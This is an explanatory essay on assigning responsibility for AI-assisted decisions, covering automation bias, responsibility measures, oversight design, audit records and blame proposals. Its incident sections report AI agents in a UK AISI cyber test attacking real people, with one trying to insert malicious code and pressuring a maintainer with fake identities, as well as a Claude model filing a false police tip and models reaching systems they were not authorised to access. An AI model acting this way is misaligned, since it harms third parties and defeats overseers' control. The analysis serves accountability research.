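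People may also defer in ways that accuracy figures do not reveal. In an experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people without recommendations wanted fairly strong evidence before giving a positive answer. Recommendations led people to accept weaker evidence, and their standards kept shifting as they used the system. An employer who looked only at overall performance could easily have missed this. The participants were not experts, who might keep to their standards better.

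In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people made pretrial decisions from case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. A court that relied on such people to correct a biased score would have had very little protection against that bias.

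AI may also weaken users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* points to growing evidence of this effect. In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) report a study of more than 1,200 managers, who found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. The managers also assigned individuals 9 percentage points less accountability for errors and the AI 8 points more.

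Fortune (2026) reports that nearly a third of managers in the research presented AI as a teammate or employee. Even if this makes managers feel less responsible, they are still responsible for checking a report written by software that their company calls a colleague.

Training does not reliably solve the problem. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites a study of medical decision software in which people with moderate knowledge of AI over-relied on it more than novices or experts did. Holding people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance did reduce automation bias. This supports the argument that the prospect of blame makes Herbert more careful, though it can help only if he has the means to act on his doubts.

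### Measuring what the overseer contributes

An overseer who nearly always agrees with a machine may be adding very little. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure this. They ask how much uncertainty about the person's decision remains once we know what the machine recommended. For a choice between two actions, the score is

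$$\text{Resp}=\frac{H(X\mid Y)}{H(X)}=\frac{H(X,Y)-H(Y)}{H(X)}.$$

Here *Y* is the machine's recommendation, *X* is the person's decision, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If one action has probability *p* and the other 1 − *p*, the entropy is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 0 when the choice is certain and 1 when both actions are equally likely. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the decision before we know the recommendation, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the uncertainty about the decision and the recommendation together. A person whose decisions we could predict perfectly from the recommendations scores 0, and one whose decisions are unrelated to them scores 1.

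Suppose software recommends that a bank approve half of its loan applications and refuse the rest. A loan officer departs from 10% of the approvals and 10% of the refusals. She still approves half of the applications overall, so *H*(*X*) is 1, and her score is

$$-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx 0.33+0.14=0.47.$$

If she departs from only 1% of the recommendations, her score falls to about 0.08. Changing one decision in ten gives her almost half of the maximum score, so the score is not the share of decisions she changes.

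The score also does not depend on whether the officer's changes are correct. Suppose 10% of the software's approvals and 10% of its refusals are wrong. One officer corrects every error, so all her decisions are right. Another rolls a ten-sided die for each application and reverses the recommendation whenever it lands on 1, so 82% of her decisions are right, compared with 90% of the software's. Both officers score 0.47. An officer who ignored both the software and the applications and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum. This happens because Douer and Meyer assume the system contains no random noise and credit the person with everything the machine's output does not explain.

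Low scores can mislead too. An officer who studies every application and finds that the software is always right scores 0, and so does one who follows every recommendation without reading anything. Only the first would have caught a mistake. If the second let a mistake through, her score would not excuse her, because she could have read the application and chose not to.

The measure is more useful for comparing designs than for judging people, because it describes a person's average causal contribution over many decisions, not their blame for a particular one. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) discusses a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise an attack whenever a light comes on. The operator has no other information and could score above 0 only by guessing, even though a government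 could truthfully say that a human authorises every attack.

The same paper reports two experiments. In the first, 60 students acted as factory inspectors, judging from the length of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective, while a green or red light showed a machine's classification. Half of the students did a hard version of the task, in which they could be right about 69% of the time without help, and the others did an easier version, in which they could be right about 87% of the time. Every student used both a weak machine, which was right 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. In the second experiment, 30 students did the hard version with two strong machines, one of which flagged far too many items as defective for the students' purposes.

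The table compares the score a perfectly rational person would get with the students' actual scores and their own ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they had contributed.

| Experiment | Student's task | Machine | Predicted score | Actual score | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| First | Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
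| First | Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Hard | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Hard | Strong, but flags too much | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Students generally felt they had contributed more in the conditions where they actually had. The correlation between actual and felt contribution was 0.94, but it is based on only six averages, so it does not show that individual students judged themselves well. The questions also asked how much students had relied on the machine, not whether they would deserve blame for a mistake. When Douer and Meyer asked whether another person using the machine would remain responsible, students with the hard task and the strong machine gave an average answer of 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. These questions are too different to compare directly, but the students do not seem to have thought that contributing little removes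 a person's responsibility.

When the task was hard and the machine was strong, students relied on the machine much less than they should have. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better to follow the light. Relying too little on a machine is therefore a danger as well as automation bias, and an employer who urges overseers to trust their own judgement may get more errors. The students learned after every item whether they had been right, which many real overseers never find out.

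### When the overseer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of the accidents she examines is the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never regained control. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation normally flew the aircraft at that height, so they had had little practice flying it by hand there, and they had only a few minutes to work out what was wrong. They had the power and authority to save the aircraft, but little of the time or understanding they needed.

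Office workers can end up in a similar position without any emergency. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 people who used AI at work in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs the AI was an *assistant*, and the worker made the final decision. In others it was an *arbiter*, which might approve or deny a loan and leave the worker to explain the result to the customer. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," said one worker quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). These workers wanted explanations they could pass on and a way to report circumstances the software could not take into account, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency.

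The AI could also act as a *manager*, and its schedules became the default. Workers could depart from them, but this authority was mostly formal. One worker said that departing from a schedule "feels like the decision that needs defending".

*From Tool to Agent* calls the general problem an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which workers are held responsible for outcomes they no longer fully decide. A loan officer who cannot change a refusal is not to blame for it, or for being unable to explain software the bank chose.

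The researchers chose 16 interviewees who contrasted with one another and did not speak to the managers who bought the software, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. Still, Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports a similar finding from several years of research in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where employees had to defend AI decisions that they did not make and often did not fully understand.

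### When adding a person closes a gap

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group advised companies to name a human who is accountable for every decision, as SmarterArticles reports. Naming someone lets people know whom to ask, but it does not make that person culpable. An overseer is culpable only if they could have prevented the harm with reasonable care. One way to test this is to ask whether a competent and attentive person with the same workload, information and authority would probably have caught the mistake.

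Suppose a benefits office tells a caseworker to approve 300 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. She has 96 seconds for each, but a proper check takes ten minutes. She approves a wrongful refusal because nothing about it looks odd at a glance. No one in her position could have properly checked every decision, so blaming her would only shift blame away from whoever set the quota. Now suppose the office reduces the number to 40, which gives her enough time. If she then approves a decision unread so that she can go home early, and a proper check would have revealed the mistake, she is to blame.

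Even with the impossible quota, she may be to blame if she signs a statement that she has checked all 300 decisions, because she would be giving her managers and the public a false assurance that the safeguard works. She deserves less blame if she would have lost her job by refusing to sign, and signing does not make her responsible for the software's mistakes.

When an overseer's instructions matter more than any single approval, responsibility depends on what went wrong with those instructions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues would hold the professor at fault if she never told her agent to give students priority and should have known that it mattered. They would expect the software's provider to answer for the failure if she gave clear instructions and the software didn't follow them.

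Adding an overseer can also make a system worse. Suppose Ana's hospital asks a doctor to review the model's diagnoses, and the doctor overrules the model in a random half of the 540 cases where they disagree. On average, the doctor corrects 60 of the model's errors and introduces 210 new ones. The hospital now has someone to blame, but the number of wrong diagnoses rises from 200 to 350. Douer and Meyer think regulators and designers will have to decide case by case whether more human involvement is worth a loss in performance.

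A doctor with better judgement might correct 60 of the model's errors and introduce only 20. The total would fall to 160, and the hospital would have a good reason to employ her. But Ana might still be among the 80 patients whom the doctor and the model both misdiagnose. Even if no one was to blame, Ana could ask the doctor how they had missed her cancer and get an answer from someone who had looked at her scan.

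## Assigning responsibility in design, testing and maintenance

An overseer has only the time, information and authority that other people provide. In Ana's hospital, managers decide whether a doctor reviews her scan, developers decide what the doctor sees on the screen, and someone in purchasing may decide whether anyone retests the model next year. Johnson and Noorman's principle that humans remain responsible for what machines do will change little for these people until someone turns it into specific duties for each of them.

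### Meaningful human control as a design standard

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned it into a standard with two conditions. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to make that standard usable for engineers.

A system meets the *tracking condition* when it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Uber's test car failed this condition in Tempe because its software did not account for people crossing between intersections.

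The *tracing condition* is that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper understanding of what it can do and why its effects matter morally. Meeting this condition is different from tracing a harm back to an earlier decision, but it makes such tracing more likely to succeed, because a person with that understanding meets the epistemic condition. The tracing condition alone is easy to meet, since Uber's trainers understood the danger that the software did not account for.

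Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore add four properties that a system needs. One of their examples is an employer who asks job applicants to record answers on video. Software trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews scores each applicant's words, tone of voice and facial expressions. Everyone above the employer's pass mark advances to the next round, and nobody receives an explanation of the scores.

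The first property is an explicit definition of the situations in which the system can operate and those in which it should. An engineer would ask applicants and employers what matters to them, write down the permitted uses, and build in limits that keep the system to those uses. Some aircraft already block commands that would take them outside safe flying conditions, and software can keep a drone out of a forbidden area. Moral limits, such as an employer's rule that no software should judge applicants by their faces, are harder to enforce because people disagree about them.

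The second property is that the people and the software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is steering while the software has handed control to the driver, nobody is steering. For a self-driving car, an engineer would decide whether representing a pedestrian's position and path is enough, or the car also needs to estimate the pedestrian's age and intentions. In hiring, the engineer would check that "creativity" means the same thing to the employer, the applicants and whoever labelled the training data.

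The third property is that everyone has enough authority to meet their responsibilities and enough ability to use that authority well. This covers much of what an overseer needs. A manager with the final say over hiring, for example, may lose the ability to use it well by approving the software's list every time. An engineer would find out how quickly people notice and correct a mistake, and design alerts and handovers to fit that speed.

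The fourth property is that people can trace what the system does back to human decisions, and trace those decisions forward to their effects. Suppose raising the pass mark from 60 to 70 saves the employer 30 interviews but excludes every applicant with a stammer. Whoever raises it should know about this effect beforehand, and anyone who later investigates a rejection should be able to find out who raised it and why. An engineer would therefore log people's decisions as well as the software's scores.

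Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. They let people who know the particular case decide how much of each is enough. That is reasonable, but it leaves designers with the hardest judgement, and critics have complained that the concept is ill-defined. Human control also does not guarantee good behaviour. An employer who wanted to exclude older applicants could have excellent control over software that did so. Nor does it guarantee that someone is to blame for every harm, since Ana's hospital could meet the standard and still misdiagnose her.

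### Stating who is responsible for what

A log of decisions is little help if investigators disagree about what they are looking for. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) suggest breaking questions of responsibility into statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. Responsibility can be causal, moral, legal or part of a role. An occurrence can be a decision, action, omission or consequence, such as an injury. They mark an AI system's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones, which makes seven kinds of occurrence in all.

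Assigning responsibility precisely matters because a radiologist may be responsible for acting on a diagnosis but not for the threshold at which the software flags a scan.

They count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. This definition is deliberately broad, because being a cause only makes someone a candidate for blame. To be morally responsible, a person must also meet the control and epistemic conditions. It is then fair to ask that person for their reasons, but blaming them also requires finding that they fell short of a duty or a reasonable standard of care.

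The example is an invented collision at sea. A remote operator on shore sees that a crewless cargo ship is about to hit another vessel, but the connection fails before he can change the ship's course. The ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining heavily, salt covers the camera lenses, and the software does not detect the other vessel. The ships collide, and several of the other vessel's crew die. The table applies the framework to five of the actors, each of whom helped cause the collision.

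| Actor | Occurrence | Role | Morally to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance software | Did not detect the vessel | A task, but no moral or legal duty | No, because it is not a moral agent |
| Remote operator | Sent no command to turn | To follow the rules for avoiding collisions | Not for the missing command, but possibly for failing to raise an alarm |
| Shipowner | Left salt on the lenses | To inspect and maintain the cameras | Yes, if it skipped cleaning out of indifference or to save money |
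| Camera manufacturer | Supplied cameras that salt could blind | To design for use at sea | Yes, if it ignored an obvious hazard |
| Communications provider | Lost the connection | To maintain an adequate service | Yes, if it neglected a fault it could have foreseen |

Porter and colleagues also give four criteria for assigning a role fairly. The role must be clear, suit its purpose, be feasible, and not conflict with the person's other duties. For example, a role that requires someone to take over an autonomous vehicle safely in under ten seconds is not feasible.

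The framework cannot determine whether the shipowner was careless, and its inventors describe it as a step to take before solving responsibility gaps. It may be most useful before launch, when people can still fill an empty cell in the table. For example, if nobody knows whose job it is to clean the lenses, they can assign someone before the ship sails.

### Turning gaps into requirements

Software teams already have methods for turning a customer's goals into program requirements. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) adds steps to these methods for finding responsibility gaps in software built around generative AI.

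Analysts first record how often people can intervene in the software and how much of its reasoning they can see. They then list the people involved, each person's authority, and how each person interacts with the software. Finally, they compare each person's role with the software and write requirements to correct the mismatches they find.

In the analysts' example, a law firm uses software to find risky clauses in contracts and suggest revisions. A paralegal approves the revisions and a senior lawyer oversees the process. The software works largely on its own, and its suggestions are hard to trace to any law or precedent, so the paralegal cannot properly check the work she approves. The lawyer supervises in principle, but no procedure makes clear who answers for the result. The analysts would require the software to show its sources, its confidence and a brief reason for each revision, and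 to keep detailed logs. The paralegal would have to check the evidence before approving anything, and the lawyer would have to audit the logs periodically.

To test the method, Mao and colleagues recruited 24 people, 17 of them computer science students. Each person wrote requirements for two imaginary medical documentation systems, using an ordinary method for one and adding the new steps for the other. Two experts rated the requirements from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them.

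| Quality rated by the experts | Ordinary method | With the new steps |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.63 | 3.67 |
| Consistency | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Links between gaps and requirements | 3.67 | 4.46 |
| Traceable reasoning process | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Overall quality | 3.71 | 3.88 |

The new steps seem to have produced tidier documents without helping people find many more problems. Participants rated the steps' overall effectiveness at 4.33 out of 5 on average, but the questionnaire asked them to agree or disagree that the new approach was better, which may have encouraged them to agree. They also used the ordinary method first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The extra steps added only about a minute and a half to a half-hour task, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent gaps in a working product.

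A requirement can also create a moral crumple zone if the paralegal, like the caseworker with 300 decisions a day, has no time to carry it out. The method lets analysts choose whether to include workload in their description of a role, but making this compulsory would be safer.

### Who decides that a system is ready

Suppose Ana's hospital will accept a model only if it misses fewer than 1% of cancers, and the developer tests it on 300 scans that show cancer. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would still get all 300 right about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A perfect score is fairly good evidence. But if the developer can draw new scans after a failure and try up to ten times, that same model has about a 40% chance of at least one perfect score. The hospital should set the threshold, the number of scans and the number of attempts in advance, and assign someone who gains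 nothing from a pass to keep count.

Setting the figure at 1% also means deciding how many patients may go untreated, and the developer has no special right to decide that. The hospital is better placed to make the decision, preferably after asking patients, and should record who agreed to it.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a release. Under Porter and colleagues' criteria, an engineer's duty to deliver a product on time should not conflict with the duty to make it safe. Uber's head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, so he was badly placed to halt the cars he was supposed to keep running. A better choice is someone who can delay a release without permission from the person who set the deadline.

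Even a sincere reviewer may not have enough time to find a problem. Before using its model Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of whether the model behaved as intended. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use. Someone therefore still needs the authority to stop a system after its release.

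The people who run a test have to answer for it too, because a test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked seven models to find protected data in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

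People chose the conditions that made this possible. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. It did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits, although agents also overstepped their limits when the instructions were correct.

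The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Monitoring the agents as they worked could have caught the behaviour sooner, but no one had set this up.

AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the incident. It had once judged the risk of internet access acceptable, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is introducing real-time monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It also told the affected people and began arranging an outside review and searching old tests for similar behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts.

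Neither organisation disputes the main facts, but at first they emphasised different ones. In a statement in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need to discuss how to evaluate such agents safely, which put the attention on the test. It later investigated the model's conduct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, and that the safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models were switched off.

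Both organisations had work to do, since Anthropic trained the model and AISI controlled where it ran. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. This seems the right way to assign the tester's role, because such a test is meant to find out whether a model can be dangerous, so the tester cannot rely on the model to behave well.

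No one at AISI foresaw these particular attacks, and the report says their severity was unexpected. But AISI had already weighed the risks of internet access, and anyone who gives a hacking agent access to real computers can foresee that it may attack one. AISI says its configuration was common practice, which may reduce the blame any one tester deserves, but human decisions can still account for the outcome.

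Responsibility for a test is harder to assign when two organisations share the work. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had internet access, although their instructions said they did not. Anthropic first attributed this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed it to a "misconfiguration inside a third-party evaluation environment". Both descriptions may be true, but the second leaves out Anthropic's part in the misunderstanding. Either organisation could have prevented the incidents by checking the connection before the tests, and a written agreement could have made one of them responsible for that check.

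Anthropic also agreed to let METR, an outside research group, investigate those incidents for at least eight weeks. METR could read transcripts from outside the period in question and interview employees, who had permission to share confidential information. This arrangement comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a company's own report does, because METR can ask questions that the company did not choose.

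### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, a week before the AISI incident began, a smaller Claude model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model indicated it might have information about a case. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

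The model was working on the live internet, so a form it submitted could reach a real person. A random selection of pages was bound to include some with forms, and a rule against submitting them would have covered this case even if nobody foresaw that the model would choose a murder website. Anderson reports that Anthropic disclosed another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

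Detection took far longer than at AISI. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip for more than two months. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip.

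The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources, but the police objected strongly to the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". Anthropic accepted that its model had sent the tip. In its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it called the impact of this and similar incidents minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

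For those 81 days the police couldn't demand an explanation, because they didn't know an AI model had written the tip. They might never have found out that they were owed one. Anthropic could have shortened this gap in answerability by checking each day for forms its models had submitted, or by making the models identify themselves. The small amount of harm affects how much anyone should pay, but it doesn't excuse running the task without such checks.

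### Who looks after a system once it is running

A system can become dangerous after a successful test even if nobody changes its software. Ana's hospital originally took 5% of its scans with an old scanner. The model gets 20% of those scans wrong and about 1% of the others, for a total of 200 errors among 10,000 patients. Suppose the hospital then takes over a clinic that has only old scanners, and their share of scans rises to 20%. If the number of patients and the two error rates stay the same, the model makes 400 errors on the old scanners' images and about 84 on the rest, for a total of about 484, almost as many as the 500 the doctors would make without it.

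*Concept drift* is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the right answers. Here that relationship may be the same for each scanner, and only the mix of scanners has changed, but the remedy is similar. Somebody has to compare the model's diagnoses with what doctors later learn about the patients, separately for each type of scanner. The manager who buys the clinic may know nothing about the model, and the engineer who maintains the model may not hear about the purchase. Unless one of them has a duty to tell the other, the errors may more than double even if both do their jobs well.

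A supplier can cause a similar problem by updating the model. Suppose a new version makes 150 errors instead of 200, but 60 of them are in patients whom the old version diagnosed correctly. The supplier can accurately call this an improvement, but the hospital may still want to know which kinds of patients the new errors are likely to affect. A sensible contract would require the supplier to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available while the hospital repeats its acceptance test. The hospital must also assign someone to run the test.

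The AISI incident is a documented case of an old approval that nobody reviewed in time. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access for earlier generations of models. The same permission became more dangerous when AISI's developers supplied more capable models. AISI does not say that the permission had no owner, but a review date and a named reviewer would have made the lapse easier to prevent and to trace to a particular person.

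Mao and colleagues describe two gaps that can arise when software runs largely on its own. In an "ownership gap", several people share responsibility but none clearly answers for the outcome. In a "reactive gap", a maintainer acts only after harm occurs, so no one has the duty to prevent it. One remedy is to make approvals expire. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends releasing systems in stages, monitoring them live, and authorising them repeatedly instead of relying mainly on tests before release. If an approval lasts six months, a system without an owner will stop when nobody renews the approval, which is inconvenient but makes the missing owner hard to overlook.

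Monitoring helps only if someone acts on what it finds. Staff and members of the public need to know where to report a problem, and whoever receives the reports needs the authority to investigate them. Fear of blame can make reports less useful. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England that advises investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. They reply that investigators cannot understand an accident without discussing its causes, and should explain that someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. This is better advice, but staff will believe that explanation only if managers act in line with it.

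Someone must also be able to withdraw the system. AISI could end its test within an hour because no one depended on it. A hospital that switched off its diagnostic model would need enough doctors to do the work, and they might be out of practice. Without doctors who can take over, the hospital may keep using a failing model. It should therefore decide in advance how many errors will trigger a withdrawal, who will order it, and how doctors will keep up their skills.

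### What records must show

Ordinary software logs are designed to help engineers fix faults. They may not show who wrote an entry, in what order events happened, or whether someone has deleted something. This is a serious weakness when several companies each have a reason to blame the others. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a stricter record for groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors who send one another commands.

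Each message in this record contains five things:

- its author
- its content
- the earlier messages that the author acted on
- the effect that the author meant it to have
- a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce

At regular intervals, a program calculates a short code from all the messages and publishes it. If someone later changes or deletes a message, the record will no longer match the code, so the manufacturer, the operator and the insurer can all check that they have the same record.

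After an accident, Audita first rules out commands whose effects never reached the outcome, such as an order to a robot that was locked. It then looks for the smallest changes that would have prevented the harm, and replays events to check them. Each cause gets a score:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|X|+|W|}$$

Here |*X*| is the number of messages that would have to change, and |*W*| is the number of other facts that must be held fixed for the change to make a difference. Suppose two robots each put a crate on a shelf and the shelf collapses. If either crate alone was heavy enough to break it, both commands would have to change, so each scores 1/2. If the shelf broke only because both crates were there, changing either command would have saved it, so each scores 1. The scores need not add up to 1, and a score of 1 does not mean that a party deserves all the blame.

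Audita reports causation separately from duty, breach and harm, so it can show that someone broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or the reverse. It also treats a failure to act, such as a supervisor not ordering a halt, as a possible cause.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving maths problems and on simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. On the maths problems, its average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita never named anyone, while the language models always did. The correct answers were based on much the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the results show that Audita applies the definition accurately, but not that courts or victims should accept that definition.

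The method also assumes that investigators can replay the system exactly, that all influence passes through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a key. The second assumption would often be false. For example, a perfect record of the messages in Uber's car would not have included the company's decision to remove the second operator. A useful log therefore also needs the human decisions that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want to record, including who chose a threshold, what they knew, and who approved the update. Whatever statutes require, an organisation can start keeping such a log before it buys any new technology.

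### What records cannot settle

Even a complete record may not show why an AI agent acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Investigators could have a full log of that reasoning and still be unsure how far to believe it. They can establish who gave the model internet access without resolving that uncertainty.

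Du and Chen prove a more general limit. If people or machines sometimes follow all their duties and still make an honest mistake, no test based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. In Ana's case, the doctor and the model may have done everything required of them and still missed her cancer. Such a test would then either condemn someone who had complied or miss an error that hurt her. An investigator could tell their entries apart from those of a correct diagnosis only by knowing that Ana had cancer, which is what the hospital was trying to find out.

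The result also depends on which duties people registered beforehand. When Du and Chen kept the causes of each incident the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Audita can find machines culpable, but Porter and colleagues hold that machines can have tasks, not moral duties. In those cases, the finding should lead investigators to the people who assigned the task and decided what counted as doing it properly. A record might prove that the shipowner cleaned the cameras twice a year, as its rules required, but people would still have to judge whether that was enough.

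## Answering for harm when no one is at fault

If the model and the doctor both missed Ana's cancer and no one was at fault, careful testing, a competent overseer and complete records would not help her much. Several people could still tell her what happened, but it is less clear that any of them would owe her an explanation or anything else.

Some philosophers think that when no one is at fault for a harm, a person can become responsible for it by agreeing to be. Others think the people who built and used the system are responsible in some sense whether or not they agree to be.

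### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, return to Sparrow's example of a weapon that attacks surrendering soldiers. They accept his reasons for not blaming the programmers or the machine, but argue that a president or high-ranking commander could sign a "blank check", publicly agreeing beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robots do. She could then be held responsible even if she did nothing else to cause the killing.

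Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, since both attach blame to someone who did not cause the harm. They think their proposal is fair because the commander consents, knows the risk and gets the prestige of high office in exchange. She would also get the credit if the robots behaved well. If someone forced her to sign, the blame would probably fall on that person instead.

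They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions as part of the job, and to a patient who consents to a medical procedure. But the captain and the patient accept only the risk of a loss, which is different from accepting guilt. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1% risk of nerve damage has no complaint against a careful surgeon if the damage occurs, yet nobody thinks the patient is to blame for it. Under a sensible rule, a captain may lose her command because of an officer's mistake, even if she trained him well and did nothing wrong.

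The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blame implies fault. If the commander took every reasonable precaution, blaming her is a mistake even if she signed, just as she could not make herself worthy of hatred by announcing that she was. If she was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she signed. Kiener thinks the same is true of criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender.

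Champagne and Tonkens might answer that the agreement creates a new way to be at fault, since breaking a promise is normally wrong. Suppose the commander promises that her robots will never shoot a prisoner, and one does. If she knew she could not guarantee this, she was already at fault when she made the promise. If she had excellent reason to believe they never would, she broke the promise through no fault of her own, and Kiener's objection applies again.

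He also considers punishing the commander without claiming that she is at fault, as the law sometimes does for minor offences. But a war crime is not a minor offence, and she would have to consent when she took up her post, long before she could know what the robots might do. Letting her decide separately for each mission would be fairer, but Kiener thinks this would reopen the responsibility gap whenever she declined. Champagne and Tonkens have a good answer, which is that nobody should deploy the robots unless someone accepts responsibility. They do not endorse such weapons, and suggest asking serving officers whether they would agree to accept that responsibility. If nobody would, that might be enough to stop the weapons' development.

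The blank check could therefore prevent harm even if it cannot make anyone culpable, because a commander who expects punishment has a strong reason to test the robots first. But this works only if punishment is likely. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon punished no one. An officer who expects similar leniency risks little by signing. If officers expect severe punishment, however, they may refuse to use even a weapon that would endanger fewer civilians than human soldiers would.

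### Making oneself answerable

Kiener keeps the idea that people can take on responsibility by saying so, but he applies it to answerability instead of blame. Someone involved with an AI system can tell the people it has harmed that she will answer for what happened. She then owes them an explanation, and may owe them an apology, continued concern, and steps to prevent a similar harm. Unlike the commander, she can take on this responsibility after the harm as well as before it.

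His main argument compares this to making a promise. If a friend promises to help you move house, you gain some control over what he owes you, because you can insist on his help or release him. The philosopher David Owens thinks promises are binding because people have an interest in having this control and in being able to give it to others. Kiener argues that people who suffer harm have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, which they can then demand or decline. Otherwise, he says, their injury is treated like damage to an object, as a matter for an insurance company. When nobody is answerable, they can be owed an explanation only if someone volunteers to answer for the harm.

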